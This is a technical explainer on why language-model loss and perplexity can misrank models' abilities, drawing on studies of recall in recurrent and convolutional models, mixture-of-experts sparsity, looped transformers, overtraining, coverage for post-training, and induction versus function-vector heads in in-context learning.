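Researchers usually describe RWKV as recurrent, but it also fits the definition of a gated convolution. Its overall loss is only 0.04 nats higher than the attention model's. Its loss is 0.66 nats higher on recall tokens and slightly lower on all other tokens. On average, recall tokens accounted for 82% of the gap between attention and gated convolutions. An attention model with 70 million parameters predicted recall tokens better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

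The two mentions of "Tim" may be ten tokens apart in one text and 500 in another. Attention finds the earlier mention by its content, while a convolution with fixed weights has to cover every possible distance. Arora and colleagues prove that, to solve an idealised version of this task, gated convolutions need wider vectors as texts get longer, while attention does not. They also made a convolutional model better than the transformer on the Pile by adding attention only at repeated pairs of tokens, in fewer than a tenth of the layers.

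In Arora and colleagues' experiments, the model with attention still had the lowest average loss. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, found roughly equal averages late in training for a transformer and a purely recurrent model, each with about a billion parameters and trained on the same mixture of data. But the recurrent model's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher on tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence. Its lower loss on nouns, verbs and similar words that did not continue a repeated sequence made up the difference.

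Theory predicts both differences. A recurrent model keeps a summary of fixed size, which can't hold an arbitrarily long text, so the model can't always copy from earlier text. A transformer can look back at any earlier token, but under standard assumptions it can't follow an arbitrarily long series of updates with a fixed number of layers. For example, if a program sets a to 1 and c to 3 and then swaps them, the value of a depends on the order of the steps, and each further swap adds another step to follow.

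Hybrid models combine attention layers with recurrent layers. Li and Merrill compared Olmo 3 7B, a transformer, with Olmo Hybrid 7B, which has nearly the same tokenizer, data and training recipe. The hybrid had a lower loss on most kinds of words. Its loss was 0.038 nats lower on content words, such as nouns and main verbs, and 0.024 nats lower on function words, such as "of" and "the". The gap was smaller for closing brackets than for opening ones and nearly disappeared on long repeated sequences.

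These comparisons use ordinary text, where many things vary at once, so Li and Merrill also built tests that control the distance between the clue and the answer, from 32 to 1,024 tokens. In one test, the text introduces two people or things with different attributes, and the model must later identify which one has a given attribute. The hybrid scored above chance at every distance, while the transformer fell below chance at intermediate distances. In another test, where the model had to close an open bracket or tag, the transformer had the lower loss at every distance. Both tests depend on earlier text, so distance alone doesn't explain which model does better.

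### Sparse models, facts and reasoning

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network in a layer with many such networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and the layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores. With 64 experts and k = 2, the layer stores 64 networks but uses only two for each token. The total parameters limit how much the model can store, while the active parameters determine the computation per token. Sparsity is the share of experts that stay inactive, about 97% in this example.

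*Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found that sparser models reach a lower loss for a fixed amount of training computation. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) confirmed this at five compute budgets. If loss were all that mattered, a developer with enough hardware memory should make a model very sparse.

But extra experts help with some tasks more than others. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) trained small models to memorise phone books of random names and numbers. Sparse models could memorise about as much as dense models with the same total number of parameters, and one with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many parameters. When models had to find the shortest path between two points in a network of 50 points, accuracy depended mainly on active parameters, and adding experts helped little. Jelassi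 and colleagues also prove that a one-layer model whose vectors are too narrow can't solve a simple problem about paths, no matter how many experts it has.

Models trained on natural text and mathematics showed the same pattern. Sparse models matched dense models of equal total size on factual questions but did worse on commonsense and mathematical reasoning. But at equal perplexity, the sparse models did better on the factual questions and about as well on reasoning.

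*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) found that among models with the same training loss, those with more active computation were better at math. The models had 8 to 256 experts per layer and were trained on 125 billion tokens. Adding experts while keeping everything else fixed continued to lower the training loss and improve scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag. But on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, the loss on the correct answers first fell and then rose, and accuracy eventually declined. In a separate set of models trained mostly on Python code, too much sparsity could also lower programming scores while the training loss improved.

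A shortage of data is probably part of the problem. With a fixed number of training tokens, each expert is trained on fewer of them as the number of experts grows. Math scores peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that more data might make sparser models preferable again. Changing the learning rate or the initial weights had similar effects on the relation between training loss and math scores, so sparsity is not the only cause of such mismatches.

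Abnar and colleagues found that, at equal loss, sparsity made no difference to tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, but sparser models did worse at reading comprehension. The researchers suspect that sparser models do too little computation per token, but say this needs more analysis.

The studies therefore reach different conclusions about how much sparsity harms a model's abilities at equal loss. One possible reason is that Jelassi and colleagues' sparse models may have been too small to show the harm in math, since Nakamura and colleagues saw dense models outperform sparse ones there only when the number of active parameters was large. The two groups also classify HellaSwag differently, Jelassi and colleagues as a reasoning task and Nakamura and colleagues as a memorisation task. The evidence that sparse models are at a disadvantage is strongest for math and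 code, and it doesn't extend to everything that researchers call reasoning.

### Running the same layers several times

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times, so it can do more steps of computation without more parameters, which helps with problems that require many steps in order. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers without writing down intermediate results. On problems with 32 numbers, a single layer solved almost none, but one layer applied 12 times solved 99.6%.

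They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of the Pile. The full model had 24 layers and about a billion parameters. They also tried a training penalty that pushes the weights of successive blocks of layers to be similar, which makes an ordinary model almost a looped one. The table gives average scores in percent. The factual questions require recall from training, and the variable tasks require working out, for example, the value of d after "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b".

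| Model | Perplexity | Factual questions | Math word problems | Variable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 24 layers, with the penalty | 7.38 | 12.5 | 36.4 | 57.2 |

The 12-layer model run twice has worse perplexity and stores fewer facts than the full model, yet it is better at math problems. Even a 4-layer model run six times, which also has worse perplexity, beats the full model on the variable tasks.

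The two 24-layer models are a cleaner comparison because they share an architecture, a size and a training text. Their perplexities differ by only 0.02, a loss difference of about 0.003 nats, but their math scores differ by 7 points and their scores on the variable tasks by nearly 10. The model in the table is the best of five versions with the penalty. The other four still beat the full model without the penalty on math, scoring between 31.0 and 32.8, but one of them did worse on the variable tasks. The direction of the effect on math therefore looks more reliable than its size.

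Saunshi and colleagues also compared the models at equal loss throughout training. Looped and ordinary models did about equally well on factual questions, but the looped models did better on math problems and questions about a given passage. It is still unclear why looping has this effect.

### How large the gaps are under a fixed recipe

These examples may be exceptions, and loss may rank models well enough if developers keep the data and training recipe fixed. Du and colleagues' results for models of one family support this, as does Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that the training text matters far more than the architecture. In Abnar and colleagues' experiments, performance on most tasks tracked loss at every level of sparsity.

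*Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compared several low-rank pretraining methods, which save memory by building the weight matrices, or the updates to them, out of much smaller matrices. One method, Fira, had the lowest perplexity at every model size, lower even than ordinary training. But CoLA led in several categories of tests at 130 and 350 million parameters, although its perplexity wasn't among the two lowest. Across 90 model checkpoints, however, predictions of test performance from perplexity alone had a correlation of about 0.87 with the actual results. Adding eight measurements of the models' weights and of the shape of the loss around them raised this only to about 0.91.

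The same comparison is some evidence against the flatness explanation. Fira ended in a flat region and CoLA in one of the sharpest, yet CoLA did better on several kinds of test. This suggests that flatness can't simply replace loss as a measure of quality. It doesn't refute the explanation, because the two models didn't have equal loss and measures of sharpness may not be comparable between methods that represent weights differently.

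The reply holds best for average scores and for small changes to the training recipe. The overall correlation can be high even when there is a large gap on one kind of task, as with Saunshi and colleagues' models. In these studies, the gaps are mainly in recalling information from the context and solving problems that take several steps. A developer who changes the architecture should test those abilities directly, even if the loss stays the same.

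### Pretraining that makes later training harder

Most people use models that have been post-trained, so a pretrained model's value also depends on how well it responds to post-training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pretraining can make a model respond less well. They compared two versions of OLMo-1B, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After both were trained on examples of instructions and answers, the version with more pretraining scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks.

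Extra pretraining can make a model worse after post-training. "Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" calls this catastrophic overtraining and attributes it to growing sensitivity, meaning that as pretraining continues, the same change to the weights does more damage to what the model has learned. Post-training has to change the weights, so it can destroy more than the extra pretraining added.

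"Catastrophic" is a strong word for a drop of about 2%, and the model was trained unusually long for its size. Its three trillion tokens for a billion parameters come to 3,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Still, a developer who kept pretraining as long as the loss was falling could end up with a worse finished model.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite under very different conditions. With more training, their models moved to flatter regions and improved on later tasks. But these models had practically reached the entropy floor of an artificial language, so further steps could only move them between settings with equal loss. A model that trains on trillions of tokens of real text is still fitting new details, and may become more sensitive as it does.

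The theorem also suggests a drawback to reducing the learning rate, which developers usually do towards the end of pretraining because it lowers the loss. The time taken to drift towards flat regions is proportional to one over the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate makes the drift four times slower. If the theorem applied to large models, the final reduction would lower the loss while nearly stopping the drift. The proof covers only models that have already reached the lowest possible loss, so experiments would be needed to show whether this makes a model harder to tune.

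### Whether the model can find a good answer

Reinforcement learning instead requires the pretrained model to give good answers enough probability for some of them to turn up. In a typical version for math, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training raises the probability of the correct ones. If none is correct, training has no correct answer to make more likely.

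*The Coverage Principle* (2025) defines coverage as the probability that a model places on high-quality responses. It argues that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for the success of post-training and of methods such as Best-of-N, in which the model writes N answers and a separate score picks the best. Average loss can be a poor guide to coverage. Suppose each problem has one acceptable answer. Model A gives that answer a probability of 1% on every problem. Model B gives it 90% on half the problems and 0.011% on the other half. Both have an average loss of 4.6 nats per answer. The table shows the share of problems for which at least one of N answers is correct.

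| Number of answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 45% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% |
| 100 | 63% | 51% |
| 500 | 99% | 53% |

B is far better for someone who needs the first answer to be right. But A is the better starting point for reinforcement learning with hundreds of attempts per problem, because on half the problems B almost never produces a correct answer.

The main theoretical result of *The Coverage Principle* is that training on next-token loss tends to produce good coverage, and that coverage carries over to new data faster than the loss does. One reason is that the total loss on an answer adds up over its tokens, so it can grow with the length of the answer even when the model gives good answers enough probability. The paper doesn't argue against training on next-token loss, but it concludes that developers can sometimes choose a better saved copy of a model for post-training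 by a criterion other than the lowest loss.

Post-training also doesn't necessarily remove differences that arose in pretraining. Nakamura and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train their models further on the GSM8K training problems. Scores improved at all levels of sparsity, but models with too many experts still did worse than less sparse ones, even though the sparser models had lower pretraining loss. Taking the most common of 128 answers from each model didn't remove this gap either.

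### Why post-training can raise the loss on web text

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the probabilities of the text, while reinforcement learning rewards it for producing answers that score well, which can require different probabilities. In the earlier example, the source continues with "yes" 90% of the time and "no" otherwise. A model that matches these probabilities exactly has the lowest possible loss, 0.47 bits, but if it samples its answers from them, it agrees with the source only 82% of the time. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 99.9% agrees 90% of the time, but its loss is 1.00 bit because it gives "no" a probability of only 0.1%. Training that rewards agreement would therefore favour the second model and more than double the loss.

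Post-training also changes the kind of text a model produces. On a web page, the question "How do I reset my router?" might be followed by another question, a username or an advertisement, but a chatbot should answer it. If post-training lowers the probability of an advertisement from 20% to 1%, the chatbot improves, but its loss rises by 3 nats wherever a web page continues with an advertisement.

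The loss on web text therefore can't rank finished models by how useful they are. The loss measured before post-training can't either, because models that start with the same loss may receive different kinds and amounts of post-training and may respond differently to it. Loss can mislead even when comparing a model with its own earlier version. In Tjuatja and Neubig's comparison of Llama-2-7B with its chat version, a ranking by loss would put the chat version below the original.

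## In-context learning measured by loss and by tasks

Researchers also use loss to work out which parts of a model produce an ability. In 2022, a jump in one loss-based score suggested that language models learn from their prompts mainly through attention heads that copy repeated text. When researchers later measured the same ability by task success, they found that different heads mattered most.

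In-context learning is a model's ability to use its input to make better predictions without any change to its weights. Researchers measure it by loss and by performance on tasks, and the two measures can give conflicting results.

### Few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference

The more familiar measure, few-shot accuracy, became popular with GPT-3 in 2020. The prompt gives a few solved examples of a task followed by an unsolved one, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", and the model has to continue with "Cairo". The score is the share of prompts that the model completes correctly.

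The other measure needs no tasks. It compares the model's loss early and late in ordinary documents:

token-loss difference = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

L₅₀ and L₅₀₀ are the average losses on the 50th and 500th tokens of each document. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, chose the 50th token because the language and type of document are clear by then, and the 500th because it is near the end of a 512-token context. If a model's loss is 2.9 nats at the 50th token and 2.5 at the 500th, the difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th.

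Many things can make the 500th token easier to predict, including the topic, the writer's style and phrases that have already occurred. Few-shot accuracy depends more narrowly on working out a task from examples and applying it to a new case. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their measure doesn't isolate particular behaviours, but preferred it because it is more general and doesn't depend on a choice of tasks.

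### How an induction head continues a repeated sequence

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. Suppose a text begins "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The prediction of "sat" takes two steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at the position of the first "sat" attends to the token before it. It adds to the vector at "sat" the information that the preceding token was "cat".
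2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "cat" has a query that matches the keys of positions preceded by "cat". Most of its attention therefore falls on "sat", and its output raises the logit of "sat".

The same steps promote "on" at the next position, then each later word of the sentence in turn. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that a standard transformer needs two attention layers for this because the vectors at the first "sat" and the second "cat" initially share no information.

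The method doesn't depend on what the words mean, so researchers can test for it with random tokens. They give the model a random sequence twice and look for heads that, during the second copy, attend to the token that followed the current one in the first copy. Olsson and colleagues count a head as an induction head if it also raises the logit of the token it attends to.

Induction heads should increase the token-loss difference, because they have more earlier text to copy from at the 500th token than at the 50th. It was unclear how much of the difference comes from copying, and whether the same heads also explain few-shot learning.

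### The bump in the training curve

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters, saving copies of each during training. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss briefly fell more steeply, making a visible bump in the training curve. One-layer models, which can't form ordinary induction heads, had no bump, and their token-loss difference never rose much.

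The changes in individual predictions also looked like copying. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys" after earlier mentions of the name, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

To test whether induction heads caused the jump, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it. This makes the previous-token head unnecessary, so a single layer can do induction. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual.

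Olsson and colleagues' strongest evidence came from ablations. In small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference seemed to come from induction heads. In small models that also had feed-forward layers, removing these heads reduced the difference too, but the result was harder to interpret because attention and feed-forward layers can work together. The team had no ablations for their large models. They rated their overall evidence as follows.

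| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward networks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence for large models has another possible explanation. The bump may mark the point at which a model learns to use several layers together, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form at once. The timing is also less precise for these models because each has only about 15 saved copies.

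Olsson and colleagues found heads in their largest model that copied random sequences and also performed more abstract tasks. One helped translate between English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. On similar problems, this head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category. These examples make it plausible that induction heads help with few-shot tasks, but they don't show how much.

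After the jump, the score stayed at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training, and it was nearly the same for tiny models, even one with two layers, as for the 13-billion-parameter model. Larger models predicted tokens better throughout the text, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so both losses in the formula fell by about the same amount and their difference was nearly unchanged. A score that varies so little with model size is unlikely to track few-shot ability closely.

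### Function-vector heads

Meanwhile, two groups, led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel, had found a different mechanism. The outputs of some attention heads encode which task the examples in the prompt demonstrate, and the sum of these outputs is called a function vector. A function vector taken from prompts about capitals can make a model name the capital of a new country even when the prompt has no useful examples.

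In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. They gave every head two scores.

An attention head's induction score is measured on sequences of 50 random tokens followed by a copy of the same 50. At each token in the copy, the head gives some share of its attention to the token that came after the matching token in the original 50. The score is the average of these shares, which Yin and Steinhardt took over 1,000 sequences.

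The function-vector score measures a head's effect on the answer. The researchers averaged the head's output over normal prompts for a task, each with ten examples. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that "Greece" might go with "Beijing", and replaced the head's output with that average. The score is how much the replacement raised the model's output for the right answer, averaged over many tasks.

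Yin and Steinhardt classed the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by function-vector score as function-vector heads. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. The comparison is weak evidence in the smallest model, where 2% of the 48 heads is about one head. In a model with 1,024 heads, each group has about 20, so a 15% overlap means three shared heads. Function-vector heads also tended to be in slightly later layers than induction heads.

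The induction and function-vector scores are still correlated. In most of the models, the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and the induction heads ranked about as high on function-vector score. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores may therefore also remove heads that encode the task.

### Removing one kind of head and keeping the other

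Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads, replacing each head's output with its average over the task prompts. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with 100 prompts for each. As a baseline, they removed the same number of heads at random.

When heads were removed by score alone, both function-vector heads and induction heads seemed to matter. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more, especially in larger models, but removing induction heads still reduced it more than removing random ones. The two effects converged with the removal of more heads, because the two sets increasingly overlapped.

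They then repeated the experiment, but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind had similar effects.

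The token-loss difference, measured on 10,000 texts from the Pile, gave the opposite ranking. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap shrank as models grew. Below 160 million parameters, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads. A researcher who used only the token-loss difference could therefore misidentify which heads contribute most to few-shot learning.

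The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Their score measures an effect on few-shot answers, so heads that score highly should matter for few-shot accuracy, whereas the induction score only measures where a head attends. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by scoring the heads on some tasks and testing the ablations on others. The bias also doesn't explain why removing the induction heads of larger models had so little effect. The exclusion rule can't show which function matters in a head that has both, but function-vector heads with low induction scores were important on their own.

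### Heads that change roles during training

Yin and Steinhardt also scored heads in seven Pythia models at eight training checkpoints each. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their average score then levelled off or fell slightly. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy started to improve when the induction heads formed but continued to rise throughout training.

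Many heads that ended up as function-vector heads first looked like induction heads. Their induction scores rose early in training, then fell as their function-vector scores increased. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. A head's role at the end of training can therefore differ from its role when the bump appeared.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. One is that induction is a stepping stone, which the model replaces with a more effective mechanism. This fits the order in which the heads appear, but some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training. The other is that the same heads perform both functions, and their induction scores fall because their attention becomes more varied. This is harder to reconcile with the ablations, where function-vector heads without much induction activity still mattered. They suggest testing the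 stepping-stone idea by suppressing induction heads during training.

### Training a model not to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a test of this kind on billion-parameter models. They trained one model normally and another, HAPAX, with a loss that leaves out every token an induction head could predict. For example, if "Privet Drive" has already appeared in the text, the loss leaves out "Drive" after the next "Privet". The excluded tokens made up 31.7% of the training tokens.

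HAPAX was 66% less accurate than the normal model at copying random tokens. Only one of its 128 heads ever gave more than 80% of its attention to the expected token in the induction test, compared with 12 heads in the normal model. The normal model's token-loss difference jumped early in training, while HAPAX's got worse.

HAPAX could still learn from few-shot examples. On 34 tasks that require new answers rather than copies, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues removed examples that had the same answer as the question, HAPAX scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%. Function-vector heads also developed in HAPAX and remained important for the tasks.

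Overall loss also failed to track the few-shot ability. HAPAX and the normal model acquired it at about the same time, even though at step 5,000 HAPAX had a loss of 3.76 nats on held-out text, compared with 2.67 for the normal model, which made its perplexity nearly three times as high. A control model trained with the same number of tokens left out at random had a loss of 2.70, so HAPAX's higher loss came from which tokens were left out, not how many.

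The experiment shows that few-shot learning doesn't require the abrupt formation of strong induction heads. Induction may still play a part, because some weak matching heads remained. The main comparison used only one training run per model, and both models were poor at many of the tasks, averaging about 4 to 6% on translation. On three sentence-level tasks, HAPAX did much worse than the normal model (9.4% against 39.2%) when the examples could include the right answer.

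### Adding text that rewards copying

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried instead to encourage induction heads. Their method, Bi-Induct, mixes short artificial snippets into the training text. Each snippet consists of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens. The chance of inserting one before a natural text started at 50% and fell steadily to zero. Another version repeated the tokens in reverse order, and a third mixed the two. Sabry and Belz trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation for every version of a given size.

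At the two smaller model sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers and slightly increased their number. The paper's abstract calls the increase in induction activity reliable, but the detailed results are less clear at a billion parameters. At that size, the model trained only on natural text had the higher early peaks, and 12 of its selected heads had positive induction scores, compared with six for the model trained on forward copies.

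The snippets didn't reliably improve few-shot accuracy. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best Bi-Induct version at each size scored within 0.3 points of the natural-text model. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the models performed similarly at the smaller sizes, but the natural-text model was clearly better at a billion parameters.

The natural-text models also had the lowest perplexity on held-out natural text at every size.

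| Training text | 0.13 billion | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | 21.8 | 16.0 | 14.1 |
| With forward copies | 25.8 | 17.9 | 14.9 |
| With reversed copies | 26.2 | 18.2 | 14.9 |
| With both | 26.2 | 18.2 | 14.9 |

In the smallest model, forward copies raised the loss by about 0.17 nats without much effect on the simpler tasks. At a billion parameters, they raised it by only 0.06 nats, yet the natural-text model was clearly better at those tasks. A larger gap in loss therefore didn't mean a larger gap in few-shot ability. Sabry and Belz acknowledge that the higher loss and weaker task performance may both be partly due to the snippets displacing natural text.

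Sabry and Belz's ablations seem to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's. Removing the top induction heads from the largest natural-text model cut its score on the simpler tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads. But they chose these heads by induction score alone, so some may also have been function-vector heads. Many of the tasks also involve selecting or slightly changing a word from the prompt, which copying should help with. The drop was smaller in every Bi-Induct model of that size, between 8.7% and 14.5%. Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets spread copying over redundant heads, so that no small group was essential.

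### In-context learning that fades while the loss falls

A model can also lose the ability to learn from its context as its loss falls. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using small transformers that labelled images of handwritten characters. Each training sequence had eight images with their labels, followed by a ninth image for the model to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could copy the label from the context. It could also memorise the label in its weights, because each character kept the same label throughout training.

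To find out which method a model used, Singh and colleagues gave it sequences in which they randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two characters. Memorised labels don't help there, so only a model that uses the context can beat the chance level of 50%. Accuracy on this test rose early in training and later fell back, while the training loss continued to decrease. An earlier study with the same settings missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million.

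The training loss didn't show the change from copying to memorisation because both methods produced the right labels on the training sequences. Singh and colleagues suspect that memorisation eventually replaces copying because attention can't put all its weight on the matching example, which keeps the probability that copying gives the right label below 1. If copying gives the right label a probability of 0.99 and memorisation gives it 0.999, both are always correct, but the loss is 0.010 nats for copying and 0.001 nats for memorisation. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) discusses a similar change in transformers trained on regression problems, which first learn a general method and then specialise in a memorised set of tasks. It notes that this is unsurprising if the memorised solution has the lower loss.

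Making the models deeper didn't prevent the decline. Wider vectors and more characters slowed it, and a moderate penalty on large weights seemed to stop it for as long as the experiments ran. But with the penalty, the models memorised few or no labels, whereas large language models clearly both memorise and learn in context.

Singh and colleagues got the same result after replacing the images with token vectors from Llama models, but the task was still to match items with labels, and they did not test language models. Their experiments suggest that the huge number of rare words in natural language would delay any fading. They say this may be why nobody had reported fading in large language models.

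### The case for the loss-based measure

In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) defend the broad definition of in-context learning behind the token-loss difference. They propose that a model is doing a kind of in-context learning whenever context lowers the loss on later predictions in a non-trivial way. Learning from a few examples is then a narrow special case, alongside adapting to instructions, taking on roles, continuing series of numbers and working out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small", a model needs the context to tell that "it" means the suitcase.

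*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) also gives a theoretical argument for the wider notion. It considers a network trained on sequences of flips from many coins with different biases. Each sequence comes from one coin, so the best way to predict the next flip is to infer from the earlier flips which coin produced them. A well-trained network's loss therefore generally falls as it sees more flips, although on a fair coin the loss rises at first because the first flip makes a biased coin seem more likely. Text also comes from many sources, so training a model to predict it similarly rewards using the context.

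This is a good argument for using the token-loss difference to measure how well a model uses context in general, but not for using it to decide which heads produce few-shot learning, because the measure mixes many uses of context and copying can dominate them. The measure may also start too late for many few-shot tasks. Ten examples as short as "Greece: Athens" take up about 40 tokens, so a model may have inferred the task before the 50th token.

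Şahin and colleagues suggest calculating the token-loss difference only where copying can predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. With this change, the normal model no longer showed a sudden jump, and its score was statistically indistinguishable from HAPAX's. The revised measure still covers many uses of context besides few-shot learning, but the onset of copying no longer shows up as a general improvement.

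## Internal changes that the training curve does not show

The formation of induction heads left a visible bump in the training curve, but most of the curve is smooth, with the loss falling quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Because the curve averages the loss over all tokens, it could look the same whether every skill improved gradually or thousands of skills appeared abruptly at different times.

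### How abrupt gains add up to a smooth curve

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model to explain why loss follows a power law as models grow. They assume that knowledge comes in discrete chunks, or quanta, which a model either has or lacks. Some chunks help predict many tokens and others very few, and they assume that models learn the most useful ones first. If the usefulness of successive chunks falls off as a power law, so does the loss.

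Suppose a model learns skills numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, in order, and skill k is required for a share 1/(k × (k + 1)) of all tokens. The first skill is required for half the tokens, the second for a sixth and the third for a twelfth, and the shares add up to 1. The loss on each token is one nat higher until the model learns the required skill. Once the model has learned the first n skills, the average excess loss is exactly 1/(n + 1) nats.

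| Skills learned | Excess loss (nats) | Fall due to the latest skill (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| 10 | 0.0909 | 0.0091 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

The model learns the 100th skill as abruptly as the first, and the loss on tokens that need it drops by a full nat. The average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.0001 nats, far less than it varies from one batch of text to the next.

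Abrupt and gradual learning can both produce a smooth curve, so researchers have to follow particular tokens or tasks through training to tell them apart. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) did this with a 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, on a task where the model must choose between two names. After "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the right choice is "Mary". Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the loss on a fixed sample of text fell at every checkpoint, from 3.73 to 2.68 nats, which cut the perplexity from about 42 to 15. Over the same steps, accuracy on the names fell below the chance level of 50% and then recovered. A model that had learned to copy repeated names, but not yet to suppress the copying, would wrongly choose "John".

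### Splitting the loss by direction

Tracking the loss on single tokens isn't always enough, because predicting one token can depend on several skills that the model learns at different times. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) therefore splits each token's loss further. Its method, POLCA, treats a model's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Training moves this point, and POLCA estimates how much of each change in a token's loss comes from movement in a particular direction.

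1. At regular intervals in training, the researchers find the directions in which the average loss curves most sharply. They make each new direction perpendicular to the earlier ones. They later discard those along which the average loss rose over the whole of training, since these probably reflect back-and-forth movement rather than learning.
2. For every token x and every interval between checkpoints, they estimate each direction's contribution to the change in loss:

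   ΔL(x) ≈ Σ_b [ g_b(x) × m_b + ½ × c_b(x) × m_b² ]

Here m_b is how far the weights moved along direction b, and g_b(x) and c_b(x) are the slope and estimated curvature of the token's loss in that direction. Adding up the contributions over time gives every token a separate loss curve for each direction. Within each direction, the method drops the tokens whose curve rose and clusters the rest by the shape of their curves. Tokens whose loss changed at the same time along the same direction probably rely on the same skill.

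Splitting the change in a token's loss by direction in weight space can reveal changes that offset each other in the total. Suppose the weights move by 0.1 along one direction, where the loss has a slope of −3, and by 0.2 along another, where the slope is +1. Ignoring curvature, the first movement lowers the loss by 0.3 nats and the second raises it by 0.2, but the ordinary loss curve shows only the net fall of 0.1.

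Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried POLCA on a toy task, in which a transformer with 9 million parameters added three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer by position but didn't isolate carrying, as when 7 + 5 adds one to the next column. In the best of these clusters, 51% of tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA cluster. When they split the loss by individual weights instead of by directions, the figure was 79%.

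They also counted hidden breakthroughs, meaning clusters whose sharpest change came after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. These made up 35.5% of POLCA's clusters and none of the clusters formed from the ordinary curves. Both comparisons somewhat favour POLCA because it clusters the tokens again for each direction, which gives it more clusters to pick the best from. The formula for the sharpest change, as printed, also marks the point where a falling curve levels off, so a drop that began before step 1,000 could count as hidden if it ended later.

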